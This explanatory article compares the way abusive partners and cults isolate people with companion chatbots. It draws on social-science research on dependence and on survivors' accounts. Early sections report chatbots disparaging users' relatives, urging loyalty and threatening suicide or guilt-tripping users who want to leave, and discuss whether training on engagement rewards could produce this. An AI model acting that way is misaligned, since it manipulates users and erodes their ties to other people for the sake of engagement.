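# Isolation in abusive relationships and cults as a comparison for chatbots that displace human ties

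## What is being compared, and who made the comparison

In the study of abuse, isolation means cutting a person off from friends, relatives and other sources of support. It occurs in controlling relationships and in some closed religious, political and self-help groups, and it makes the person more dependent on whoever isolated them. Since 2024, a human rights lawyer, a linguist and several groups of researchers have compared certain chatbots with controlling partners or cult leaders. They cite messages in which a chatbot criticized a user's family, begged the user not to leave, or claimed to understand the user as nobody else could. An abuser gains something from such talk, but it is much less clear what a chatbot could gain. One common answer is that its makers benefit, because they earn more when people keep talking and may have trained the system to encourage that.

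### Partners, groups and chatbots

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of behaviour that takes away a partner's independence through isolation, monitoring, rules, deprivation and fear. The American sociologist Evan Stark developed the concept, which shifts attention from single assaults to the conditions a victim lives under every day. It is one of the central forms of partner violence, which affects about one in four women who have ever had a partner, according to World Health Organization figures in *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to these women. Coercive control has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. The Home Office definition, which the College of Policing reproduces for officers, counts behaviour as controlling when its acts are "designed to make a person subordinate and/or dependent", and the first means it lists is isolation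 from sources of support. The Home Office's *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance* describes a "purposeful pattern" by which one person exerts power over another. Both wordings include intent, so a system without purposes would fall outside them even if its messages seemed controlling.

A high-demand group asks for extensive commitment and regulates its members' lives and outside contacts. The everyday word for such a group is "cult", which many scholars avoid because using it prejudges the group. The usual example is the Peoples Temple, whose leader, Jim Jones, led more than 900 people to their deaths at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978. Steven Hassan, a counsellor and former member of the Unification Church, wrote the best-known popular account of how such groups keep their members. The Freedom of Mind Resource Center's *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control Handout* (2024) summarises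 his model, which sorts the groups' methods under behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions (hence BITE). According to the model, recruits come under control "one small step at a time".

A hostile critic objects in Bitter Winter's *The Truth, Please, About Steven Hassan* that the indicators in Hassan's model are broad enough to fit many religious, political or corporate bodies. The critic also faults Hassan's 2020 dissertation for testing the model on self-selected former members who already believed a group had harmed them, with no valid comparison group. The objection about breadth applies to chatbots too. If the indicators fit an ordinary company, they will fit a merely friendly chatbot, so showing that a chatbot meets them proves little.

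The chatbots in this comparison run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some are companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer friendship or romance with a persona that the user can often design. Others are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT. *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors*, from the California School Boards Association (CSBA), separates the two by primary purpose. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) likewise identifies companions by their offer of social companionship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) instead counts any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designers intended.

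The wider definition suits this subject better, because people also grow attached to assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users who formed such bonds unintentionally while getting work done. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship, while 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used them for emotional support or advice. In 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that 52% of US teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month. Part of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted as a companion.

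### Rewards, policies and engagement

A chatbot's policy is the rule it uses to pick replies. The policy assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far, and the program draws one. Developers first shape the policy by training the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This training alone lets the model imitate many kinds of speaker, including jealous lovers.

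Further training usually follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The system produces replies, a measuring procedure scores each reply or conversation, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is called the reward, a technical term that does not imply the system wants it or feels anything on getting it. An engagement reward rises when users talk longer, return more often or approve of what they read.

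Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is off to dinner with her sister. The chatbot's policy gives a 90% chance to a reply wishing her a good evening and a 10% chance to one asking whether her sister really listens to her. The reward is the number of messages she sends in the next hour, and the kind reply brings one message on average while the needling reply brings four. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If the two replies were equally likely, it would be 2.5, so training makes the needling reply more likely. The calculation doesn't include the sister or how often the user sees her. If the needling reply had annoyed users into closing the app, the same training method would have made it less likely.

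A company that releases two versions of an app and keeps the one with longer sessions is also selecting for engagement, even though no algorithm adjusts the app. Both this process and reinforcement learning are optimizers, meaning processes that change a system to raise a measured score. Companies seldom publish the exact scores they use, but Knox and colleagues point to XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, as explicitly optimized for engagement.

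### Who drew the comparison

The comparison between cults and abusive relationships is older than the comparison of either with chatbots. In the Psychiatric Times interview *Cultish*, the linguist Amanda Montell, who wrote a book of the same name on the language of fanaticism, said that the similarity between the techniques of cult leaders and abusive partners was one of her most humbling discoveries. She said a toxic relationship is in many ways "a cult of 1". Her examples were verbal: love-bombing (a flood of affection early on), talk of "us versus them", and stock phrases that shut down doubt. She is wary of stronger terms, and in the Women's Media Center's *This author explored the concept of cultish* she dismisses brainwashing as "just a metaphor".

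In December 2024, the human rights barrister Susie Alegre made an early application of the comparison to chatbots. *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (Alegre, 2024) called the boom in companion AI closer to "corporate coercive control" than to a cure for loneliness. She cited a Character.AI persona that told 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, who later killed himself, to "Stay loyal to me", and an early Bing chatbot that told the journalist Kevin Roose he did not love his spouse. She described such conversations as attempts to separate users from their loved ones. The word "corporate" makes the firm the controller, rather than the program. This removes one difficulty with the comparison, because a firm has purposes and can profit from a user's dependence. But a firm that wanted longer sessions may never have wanted, or noticed, the isolation. Alegre's evidence was a handful of striking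 conversations, and she did not discuss how the systems behind them were trained.

The comparison reached a wider public in November 2025, when the news site TechCrunch reported on lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over suicides and delusions among users. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family*, relays what Montell told TechCrunch. She saw love-bombing "in the way that you see with real cult leaders", and an effort to seem "the one and only answer" to the user's problems. She also spoke of a *folie à deux*, a delusion that two parties share and feed, which isolates the user because no one else can understand the new version of reality. This differs from the cult comparison, in which a leader works on a follower, because the user helps build the delusion and can lose touch with friends even if the chatbot never criticizes them. The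 notes to *The Cult of ChatGPT*, a later episode of Montell's podcast Sounds Like Cult, instead present the users as the cult, a congregation that has made an oracle out of a tool.

Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who worked with Common Sense Media on tests of three companion apps, has focused on design. In *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025), an interview from August 2025, she said that the systems are "wired to reward engagement, even at the cost of safety", and that teenagers might use them to avoid real-world social challenges and become more isolated. She did not mention abusers or cults in the interview. The isolation she describes also comes about more gently than in Alegre's account, through a companion that is easier to get on with than people are.

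Others have made both comparisons at once. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) discusses a chatbot that told a man "I feel that you love me more than her" before he took his own life, and likens its tactics to those of abusive partners and sect leaders. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) warns of technology that "learns to love-bomb at scale", but offers no evidence for the claim about training that "learns" implies.

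Knox and colleagues went furthest towards an explanation. Their paper, also from November 2025, lists potentially harmful traits of AI companions, along with possible causes and effects of each. The trait relevant to isolation is "high attachment anxiety", which includes neediness, manipulation when the user spends time with others, and hostility when the user is unavailable. They write that this behaviour "could arise from misaligned optimization objectives", meaning training goals that aim at engagement and diverge from what is good for the user. It could lead a companion to adopt the tactics of a jealous partner. They also suggest that the behaviour could come from the many examples of real and fictional jealousy in the text that language models learn from, from designers' wish to make characters believable, or from demand among users, some of whom seek out possessiveness. Character.AI,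 for example, has hosted a persona called "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues ran no experiment to compare these causes, and they present every link in their diagram as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Three claims of rising strength

People who make the comparison can mean different things. The weakest claim is that chatbots sometimes produce the same kinds of messages as abusers and cult recruiters. A stronger claim is that using chatbots affects people the way isolation by a partner or group does. The strongest is that isolating behaviour arises and persists in chatbots because it keeps users engaged, much as it persists in abusers because it keeps victims from leaving.

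Researchers can settle the claim about messages with transcripts, provided they decide in advance what to look for, such as disparaging outsiders or guilt-tripping someone who wants to leave. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom shared excerpts from their chats. The researchers concluded that the companions' behaviour at times followed patterns typical of abusive relationships. One companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. This resembles abuse, but a user had copied the persona from a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may owe more to that character than to any reward for engagement. Other messages are hard to classify. When a participant said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should and added "But until then, you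 always have me", which a good friend might also write. Because participants chose which excerpts to share, the study cannot show how common any of this is. For that, researchers need complete chat logs, or tests that send the same message to many chatbots.

A transcript can't show that a user lost a friend, even if the chatbot behaves badly in it. The claim about effects is that chatbot use causes relationship displacement, a decline in a person's outside ties, meaning relationships with anyone other than the chatbot. Testing it requires measuring users' social lives over time and comparing them with those of similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all. Without the comparison, cause and effect are easy to confuse. The Stanford Report (2026) describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few contacts use companion chatbots heavily, see others even less, and grow lonelier.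 A survey taken at one moment would find heavy users lonelier whether or not their chatbot use had reduced their contact with others and made them lonelier. Displacement could also occur without hostile messages, if a pleasant chatbot filled the evenings that users once spent with friends.

Nguyen and colleagues searched directly for such harm in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They drew up 35 categories of relational harm and based their definition of isolation on research into psychological abuse between partners. They confirmed no case of isolation, though in five conversations a user expressed less need for human company. This is weak evidence of safety, because the median chat history covered only about a tenth of a day among participants whose files had usable dates, and chat logs don't record users' contact with other people.

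The claim about cause needs evidence that isolating behaviour raises the score being optimised, that optimising for that score makes the behaviour more frequent, and that imitation of human text or the user's own choice of character does not explain it just as well. Some of this evidence exists. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that researchers tested six kinds of manipulative reply to a user's goodbye, including guilt and pretended physical restraint, and that every kind kept people on the platform longer than a control condition did. This result covers only farewells, and it does not show how the replies got into the apps. A scriptwriter could have written them, or a model could have produced them by imitating romance fiction, without any training on engagement.

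The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, skips this step when it writes that the isolation alleged in the ChatGPT lawsuits stems "directly from ChatGPT's engagement-maximizing design tactics". The cleanest test would be to train two copies of one model in the same way, except that only one is rewarded for engagement, and count how often each discourages users from seeing other people.

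## Why losing outside ties makes a person more dependent

A guilt-inducing answer to a goodbye may keep someone in a conversation for a few more minutes, but isolation works over months or years and can keep people from leaving even when they are thoroughly unhappy. Social scientists explain this through dependence, meaning how much a person would lose by leaving a relationship, given what they could get elsewhere. A partner can make someone more dependent by worsening their alternatives, without treating them any better.

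### Power and dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson treated power as a property of a relationship rather than of a person, since someone who dominates one acquaintance may defer to another. He argued that A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things B supplies, and falls as they become more available elsewhere. Those things can be anything from a loan to affection, and A may be unaware of wanting them. Availability includes how hard they are to get, so a sister with a spare bed 500 miles away is a weaker alternative than a sister in the next street. Emerson left the exact formula for experiments to determine.

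He defined B's power over A as the amount of A's resistance that B could overcome, and set it equal to A's dependence:

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B has this power even when not using it, but it shows only when B asks for something A would rather refuse. A usually has some power too, because B wants things from A. B has the upper hand because B's power is greater than A's.

Emerson illustrated this with a thought experiment about children. A and B are each other's only playmates, and they take turns deciding what to play. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B, so A has another playmate while B still depends on A. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, "without any of these parties necessarily 'understanding' what is going on". B would start agreeing to things more often, and A would notice. The same would happen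 if B had begun with a second friend and lost him. This is important for any comparison with software because it means that a change in outside ties can shift power even when nobody intends it to.

The weaker party, B, can restore the balance by no longer wanting what A offers, finding it elsewhere, making A want more from B, or reducing A's other sources. Isolation prevents B from finding other sources. The weaker party can also be the one who isolates the other. A man who fears that his partner will leave because she has better options than he does reduces her advantage by driving away her friends. Emerson's example of denying the stronger party its alternatives was a coalition, such as workers organising, but the same logic applies to the jealous partner.

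People also adapt in a way that does not change the imbalance. Someone who keeps giving in may change their values until giving in hurts less, which Emerson called cost reduction. A woman whose partner resents her friends might decide that she never liked them much. Her evenings get easier, but she is no less dependent on her partner. If she then drops the friends, she becomes more dependent.

He offered little direct evidence. He summarised two experiments in a few lines, and one result was that people conformed more to a group the less other groups accepted them. This fits the theory, but conforming in an experimental group is very different from staying with a violent husband.

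### Staying while unhappy

The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley had already drawn a related distinction in 1959, between how content people are in a relationship and how free they are to leave it. *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations* (Rusbult, 1980) describes the two standards they used. The comparison level is what a person has come to expect from relationships, based on their own past relationships and those they see around them. A relationship that exceeds this level is satisfying. The comparison level for alternatives is the value of the best option outside the relationship, which may be another partner or being alone. A relationship can fall short of what someone expects and still be better than their alternatives, in which case they are unhappy but stay.

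Caryl Rusbult's investment model adds whatever a person has put into the relationship and would lose by ending it, such as time, confidences, a home or a job. Her 1980 equation was for commitment, roughly the intention to stay. Rusbult, Martz and Agnew (1998), in *The Investment Model Scale*, describe dependence as the sum of wanting to stay, needing to stay and having no choice but to stay, which gives:

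dependence = satisfaction − alternatives + investments

Dependence then leads to commitment. Alternatives include friends, relatives and living alone, as well as other partners. They also depend on perception, so a partner who convinces a woman that her sister is tired of her has reduced her alternatives, even if the sister would readily take her in.

Friends can lower or raise a person's dependence on a relationship. A friend who would stand by a woman after a separation is an alternative to the relationship. Rusbult and colleagues count mutual friends as an investment in it, because she may lose them if the couple parts. A partner who replaces her friends with his own therefore makes her more dependent in two ways, by removing alternatives and adding investments, even though she may look as sociable as ever.

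### Sabotage and substitution

Suppose a woman rates her relationship 6 for satisfaction, her alternatives 5 and her investments 2. Her dependence is then 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. The scores are invented and the units are arbitrary.

Her partner now starts quarrels whenever her friends visit, and most of them stop coming. Her alternatives fall to 1, and her satisfaction falls to 3 because she resents the quarrels. Her dependence is now 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. This is sabotage, which means raising dependence by making outside ties worse or harder to reach.

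Suppose instead that he says nothing against her friends and becomes much better company. He listens as well as they do and is always free. Her satisfaction rises to 9 while her alternatives stay at 5, so her dependence is 9 − 5 + 2 = 6. This is substitution, which raises dependence by supplying what outside ties supplied, without attacking those ties.

| | Satisfaction | Alternatives | Investments | Dependence |
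|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| After sabotage | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After substitution | 9 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Sabotage leaves her less happy but more dependent, provided it reduces her alternatives more than her satisfaction. If the quarrels had lowered her satisfaction to 1, her dependence would have dropped to 2, and she would have been readier to leave than at the start. A controlling partner therefore has a reason to keep the relationship tolerable while he undermines her friendships. Substitution produces more dependence than sabotage in this example, 6 against 4, but that result follows from the numbers chosen and is not a finding.

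A survey that measured only her happiness would show a decline after sabotage and an improvement after substitution, but it would not detect the rise in dependence in either case. After substitution, her alternatives may not stay at 5 for long. If she turns down enough invitations because she would rather be at home, some friends will stop asking. If her alternatives fell to 3, her dependence would be 8, even if nobody had said anything unkind.

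People who compare chatbots to abusers mostly have sabotage in mind, while the easy companion that Nina Vasan worried about is closer to substitution. The equation treats both as routes to dependence, but it doesn't show whether either is wrong. *On power and empowerment* (Pratto, 2015) accepts that people depend more on a partner when they have restricted access to what they need elsewhere, but it also reviews objections to equating power with dependence. Caring for someone is also a kind of power over them, and it need not dominate or harm. Some scholars object that the approach ignores the agency of the dependent person, who can make new friends or join with others. A patient can depend heavily on a good nurse, as a prisoner does on a jailer, so high dependence isn't evidence of abuse.

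A low opinion of outsiders also doesn't show that someone else instilled it. Rusbult and colleagues cite research in which committed people disparaged tempting alternative partners of their own accord. A transcript in which a chatbot's user belittles the people he might otherwise date could reflect the same tendency.

### Tests of the investment model

In Rusbult's first experiment, 171 students read a story and imagined themselves as its main character. In the women's version, Sarah's boyfriend Robert has moved away, and John would like to go out with her. Men read the same story with the sexes reversed. Rusbult varied how appealing John was, how far away Robert had moved, and how much Sarah had invested in the relationship. Sarah had either dated Robert for a month, dated him for a year, or dated him for a year and taken a job with his father that she would feel obliged to quit if she left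 him. In all six combinations of distance and investment, students reported more commitment to the existing partner when the rival was unappealing, by 1.5 to 3.9 points on the sum of three nine-point ratings. Larger investments also raised commitment, while distance made no reliable difference. Because Rusbult assigned the stories, the experiment can show cause, but only for what students imagine they would feel.

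Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, followed dating couples over time and found a similar pattern. Their commitment grew as their satisfaction and investments rose and their alternatives declined.

Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, applied the model to intake interviews from a shelter for battered women. Women felt more committed to the partner they had fled if they had poorer economic alternatives, if they had invested more (by being married, for instance), and if the abuse had been less severe. Women who were more committed were also more likely to go straight back to their partners on leaving the shelter. A high commitment score can reflect what Rusbult and Martz called "nonvoluntary dependence" rather than devotion, as when a woman cannot pay rent.

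Every woman in that study had already reached a shelter, which the most isolated victims may never do. The interviews also can't separate the effect of poor alternatives from the effects of other things low-income women have in common. *College Women's Stay/Leave Decisions in Abusive Dating Relationships* surveyed 323 students at the start and end of a ten-week term, and its model predicted which of the abused women left. But the model also included childhood abuse, psychological distress, coping style and self-esteem, so its success is only partial evidence that alternatives matter.

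Women often give money as a reason for staying with an abusive partner. Michigan State University's *What you might not know about domestic violence and money* (2025) describes a study with the US National Domestic Violence Hotline in which 73% of survivors said they had stayed longer than they wanted because they worried about supporting themselves or their children.

### What happens to women's earnings

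The best evidence that abusive men damage their partners' alternatives comes from Finland. In *The Dynamics of Abusive Relationships*, Adams, Huttunen and colleagues (2024) used administrative records to follow women's work and pay before and after they moved in with a man who later turned violent. In the working-paper version, the same four economists (Adams-Prassl, Huttunen and colleagues, 2023) describe in detail how they linked every police report in the country from 2006 to 2019 to employment and household records. They identified 13,767 women who had started living with a man in those years and whom police later recorded as victims of his violence.

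The economists matched each victim to five other women who moved in with a partner in the same year and had no such report. The matching used the women's age, education, work and pay over several earlier years, and similar facts about the men. They then ran an event study, which lined up everyone's records by the year of moving in and tracked the gap between the groups before and after. The estimated effect is the change in the victims' earnings minus the change in their matches' earnings.

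Before the move, the two groups followed the same path, as expected from the matching. The victims fell behind immediately afterwards. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, lists the published estimates as a 12% fall in income, about €1,600 a year, and a fall of 6.7 percentage points in employment. The working paper's estimates were 6.4 points and €1,750 a year over five years. It put the loss at 26% of earlier earnings, but that figure depends heavily on the method of averaging. €1,750 is only about 14% of the €12,137 that victims earned on average in the year before moving in. The men did not make up the difference, and total household income fell too.

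About half the couples had lived together for at least two years before their first police report. For the women in these couples, the losses usually began well before any violence known to police. This fits accounts in which control starts with money, but it could also reflect unreported violence. Finnish surveys suggest that police hear of only about one physical assault in ten.

Adams-Prassl and colleagues checked several other explanations. Victims' employers and local job markets had done no worse than those of their matches. Leaving out women who had a child around the time of the move barely changed the result. The most persuasive check compares the same women across relationships. About half the victims also lived with another man during the period without any report of violence. Relative to their matches, these women earned about 20% less in the first two years with the abusive man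 than with the other one. If they simply worked less whenever they lived with someone, this gap would not appear. The abusive men's other partners also lost work, including those who never reported violence.

### The assumed motive

To explain the losses, Adams and colleagues built a model in which an abusive man sabotages a woman's options so that she will find it harder to leave. The working paper sets it out in two periods. At first the woman does not know whether her partner is abusive. In each period an abusive man chooses between violence, coercive control and decent behaviour, and his payoff is

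his share of the household's income + his enjoyment of violence or control

Violence and control both make it harder for a woman to hold a job, which costs her abuser money but also affects whether she stays. If she does not work in the first period, she cannot earn in the second, so living alone becomes less attractive. Violence shows her that he is abusive, while control only makes her suspect it, because an ordinary relationship can also get in the way of work. An abuser who looks ahead may therefore hold back his violence and use control until she can no longer afford to leave.

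The economists found that women with middling earnings or education lost the most employment, which is consistent with this reasoning. In the model, a woman with very poor options will probably stay anyway, so her partner gains little from sabotage. Keeping a woman with excellent options would take so much sabotage that he would lose a good deal of income and might give himself away.

So the model assumes that he enjoys violence and, to a lesser degree, control, and that he weighs the chance of her leaving and acts to reduce it. The police and tax records don't show either. A man who picks a fight before every shift out of jealousy, with no thought of the future, would also cost her the job, and injury or exhaustion might too. The middle-income pattern is the main evidence for planning, but Adams-Prassl and colleagues prove only that their model can produce it. The pattern may have more ordinary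 causes. Many of the lowest earners had no job to lose, and better-paid jobs may be easier to keep during a bad year at home.

The model does isolate the effect of foresight. In its second and last period, the man has no future to protect, so he considers only immediate pleasures and drawbacks and no longer has an incentive to trap her. Training that scored a chatbot only on its next reply would not create that incentive either.

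One of the Finnish results doesn't depend on any assumption about motive. To estimate how demand for women's work changed in each region, the economists used employment trends in the same industries elsewhere, which no individual couple could have influenced. When a woman's job prospects improved, abusive couples became about 5 percentage points more likely to break up, while other couples became slightly more likely to stay together. Better alternatives seem to have enabled women to leave relationships they already wanted to end, as Emerson and Rusbult would both predict.

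All of this concerns money, but friends can meet some of the same needs as a wage, such as housing. *Effect of Received Social Support on Battered Women's Commitment*, a study of 51 women in shelters, found that those who had received more resources and services were less committed to their abusive relationships. Friends can also tell a woman that her partner's behaviour isn't normal. In the Finnish model she has to work this out alone, from how he treats her and how hard it has become to hold a job. Driving her friends away would therefore help an abuser both by worsening her options and by delaying her realization that he is abusive. The Finnish records cover jobs and households, not friendships, so they can't show how large that effect might be.

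## How abusive partners cut off outside ties

Researchers rely mainly on survivors' accounts to learn how abusive partners drive away friends, and some have borrowed their categories from research on prisoners of war. The sociologist Albert Biderman's *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) drew on long interviews with American airmen whom China had released after the Korean War. About half of the 235 men had faced attempts to make them confess to crimes they hadn't committed.

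Biderman sorted the captors' methods into eight groups and put isolation first. The others were control over what the prisoner could see and hear, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours, displays of total power, degradation and the enforcement of trivial rules. In his judgement, isolation removed the social support that helped a prisoner resist, turned his attention inward and made him dependent on his interrogator. Captors could hold a prisoner in solitary confinement or isolate a whole group together. Biderman left torture off the list because inflicting pain was neither necessary nor especially effective. Attempts to get a confession through violence were particularly likely to fail, although fear of violence did help to make prisoners comply.

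According to *Bidermans Chart of Coercion Applied to Domestic Violence*, an article from DomesticShelters.org, Ann Jones, Susan Schechter and Evan Stark applied Biderman's ideas to abusive relationships. The International Cultic Studies Association, which studies high-demand groups, hosts Biderman's paper on its website. The airmen Biderman studied were already captive, but an abusive partner usually starts with someone who is free to leave, so isolation has to keep the person there as well as make them compliant.

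### Indirect control and direct coercion

Stark (2007), in *Coercive Control*, linked physical abuse to intimidation, isolation and control. Tolmie, Smith and Wilson (2023), in *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, explain that he divided abusers' tactics into indirect control and direct coercion. Indirect control makes the victim dependent through isolation, deprivation, exploitation and detailed regulation of her daily life. Direct coercion forces her to comply and wears down her will to resist through violence and intimidation.

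An abusive partner can combine several kinds of indirect control. *Speaking Through Silence* (Skoog Waller and Forinder, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 women in Sweden who had left abusive partners. One had lived in the countryside with no job and no money of her own. Her partner hid the car keys and sometimes unscrewed the spark plugs. When he let her go shopping, he phoned to check on her if she took too long.

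Terri Friesen, a Māori woman in New Zealand, faced both indirect control and direct coercion from her partner. Tolmie and colleagues recount, with her permission, that he did not allow her to socialise or even go shopping. Her mother used to park at the end of the road, hoping to see her or the children. Friesen ran away about ten times, and each time he came after her with other men and guns. Her mother's home was a poor alternative to the relationship if he could follow her there. Violence can also increase dependence by making every alternative dangerous.

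### Six isolating tactics

**Disparaging outsiders.** One of the women whom Skoog Waller and Forinder interviewed said her partner had taught her that her friends and relatives were dirty and bad. He called one after another of them a whore, but always ended by telling her, "Yes, but you must decide for yourself." She dropped them one at a time until she had no contact with anyone. If asked at the time, she might have said that she had chosen to do so.

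**Claiming exclusive understanding.** For *The Invisible Abuser*, Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025) interviewed 18 British women who had stayed attached to abusive men. All of them said both they and their partners had suffered in childhood, and this often made the relationship feel uniquely close. A participant called Anna said "We shared the same pain", but later decided that this had been an illusion to keep her around. Many happy couples also feel that nobody else understands them so well, but the feeling becomes isolating when one partner uses it to dismiss everyone else. A man in the Swedish study did this when he objected to phone calls with a grandmother or best friend and said, "Without me you are all alone."

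**Monopolising time.** Another man in that study demanded his partner's full attention, so she couldn't put the children to bed or read to them. A third kept texting his partner while she was in meetings at work. *How Does Barbe-Bleue Subjugate His Wives?* (Duque-Sánchez, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 articles, describes abusers who load women with so much housework that they have no time for other people.

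Abusive partners may punish or guilt-trip victims for seeing other people or trying to leave. A woman in Sweden started seeing her friends less because her partner assumed she was meeting men and physically examined her when she got home. Partners can also use guilt instead of force. In *Detecting Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence*, an analysis of victims' online posts, one victim describes telling a partner the relationship was over. He replied twice that this would make him commit suicide. A participant in *Gay, Bisexual, and Other Men Who Have Sex with Men’s Experiences*, which covers four Celtic nations, spoke of "emotional blackmail and guilt-tripping" as punishment for supposed wrongdoing.

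**Urging secrecy.** An abuser may not have to ask for silence if he can make talking unsafe or useless. One young woman in the Swedish study had her boyfriend present at every psychiatric appointment and felt that no help was available. A partner can also exploit silence he did not create. Ade-Oshifogun, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *The lived experience of intimate partner violence among first-generation latino immigrants*, interviewed 22 people in New Mexico and found a "culture of silence" reinforced by stigma, social isolation and fears about immigration status.

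**Controlling information.** *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland* (Spikol, McGlinchey and Armour, 2026) draws on interviews with ten men whose female partners had abused them. One said his wife used to tell him that people they knew were talking about him, which left him deeply insecure about whom he could confide in. He couldn't easily check her claims without approaching the people he had come to distrust. All ten said their partners had made false allegations about them to others. A partner who does both controls what the victim and his friends hear about each other.

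### From early intensity to having nobody to ask

Survivors often describe a similar sequence. The partner shows intense affection and presses for quick commitment, then criticizes the survivor's friends, and later punishes the survivor for seeing them. Friends drift away or the partner drives them off, and eventually nobody is left to question the partner's version of events. This sequence is a composite of many accounts, and few people describe every step.

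One of Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's participants said her partner was everything she wanted for the first year or so, but by the end she felt she was walking on eggshells. Most of the abused men in the Northern Ireland study recalled a sudden change around an event such as moving in together, marriage or the birth of a child. The early signs had been small enough to blame on stress or pre-wedding nerves. Some of the men's partners later harassed friends and relatives until those people stayed away.

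Some women in the Swedish study tried to get an outside opinion from professionals. One told family counsellors about the violence while her partner was in the room, and they advised her to think about how she could make him feel less need to control her. She stayed with him for more than ten years. Another reasoned that healthcare staff would have reacted if the abuse had been serious. Skoog Waller and Forinder therefore treat isolation as partly caused by institutions. Tolmie and colleagues go further and argue that coercive control is too narrow a concept if it covers only what the partner does.

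*Timelines of psychological, physical and sexual intimate partner violence* (McLindon, Kyei-Nimakoh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to put these events in order. The researchers surveyed women in Australia who had experienced abuse in the previous five years. They asked each woman to drag behaviours and life events onto a 15-position line in the order they first appeared in her most recent abusive relationship. Of the 1,026 women who finished the survey, 815 completed a timeline.

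| Behaviour or event | Share of women who placed it | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated me | 58% | 4.65 |
| Controlled me | 50% | 4.87 |
| Verbally abused me | 67% | 5.36 |
| Monitored me | 52% | 5.85 |
| Married or moved in together | 33% | 5.86 |
| Hit me | 38% | 6.03 |
| Used severe physical violence | 29% | 7.00 |
| Left or tried to leave | 46% | 8.38 |
| Sought help or told someone | 35% | 8.48 |

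Isolation has the earliest average position on the women's timelines, before both hitting and moving in together. But isolation and hitting are only about 1.4 positions apart on average, and the women's answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of at least 3 positions for each. The averages also describe different groups, since 473 women placed isolation on their timelines and only 310 placed hitting. A stronger test would count how many of the women who reported both put isolation first. The positions don't correspond to dates either, so one step might represent a week or several years.

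The survey item for isolation covered a partner who tried to keep the woman from seeing friends or family "or was obsessively jealous", so some of the 58% may have been reporting only jealousy. Isolation was also one of seven behaviours that qualified women for the survey, which makes the figure a poor guide to how common isolation is under other definitions of abuse. The timelines can't confirm the finer steps in the sequence, which come from interviews, because the list of behaviours left out early affection and didn't separate criticism of friends from other isolation.

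### What survivors' accounts leave uncertain

Nearly all this evidence depends on memory. The women in the Swedish study had left their partners an average of seven years earlier, and one had left 34 years earlier. Many of the men in Northern Ireland learned only after leaving that abuse could be non-physical. This may have helped them recognize an existing pattern, but it may also have led them to see warnings in ordinary quarrels. Hindsight also made it easier for them to say they "should have known".

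The volunteers may also be unusual. Skoog Waller and Forinder recruited through the social media pages of women's shelters, and Spikol and colleagues through support organisations, so their participants had found some route to help or information and had recognised their relationships as abusive. As in the shelter studies, the most isolated victims are probably missing. Researchers can learn from these interviews that a tactic occurs and how it feels, but not how often it occurs or how often it fails and the victim keeps seeing her friends.

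Studies of social networks are less consistent than the interviews. Skoog Waller and Forinder cite some studies in which abused women had networks as large as those of other women, and others in which abused women felt less supported. Both could be true, since a woman may know twenty people and still have nobody she can tell about a beating.

Isolation can also come before the relationship. Wood, Giesbrecht and colleagues (2024), in *I Couldn’t Leave the Farm*, interviewed 13 women from rural Saskatchewan, where neighbours, shelters and the police may be far away. They cite Canadian figures of 548 police-reported victims of partner violence per 100,000 people in rural areas, against 300 in urban areas. Rural areas differ from cities in other ways, so distance may not explain the whole gap. Still, a victim on a remote farm is already partly isolated, so an abuser there has less to do to cut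 her off than one in a city.

### Attachment and intermittent abuse

Some people still long for an abusive partner after they have left, which having nowhere else to go can't fully explain. The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed that this attachment, which they called traumatic bonding, forms when one partner has much more power than the other and abuse alternates with good treatment. When cruelty gives way to affection, the victim feels relief as well as pleasure, and she associates both with the person who hurt her. Biderman had noticed something similar among the prisoners, for whom occasional favours were a reason to comply and also kept them from getting used to deprivation.

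In *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, Dutton and Painter (1993) tested the theory on 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence. They used interviews and questionnaires to measure each woman's attachment to her former partner, her self-esteem and her symptoms of trauma, and repeated the measurements six months later. They also recorded how severe and intermittent the abuse had been, how power had been divided, each woman's finances and what she had invested in the relationship.

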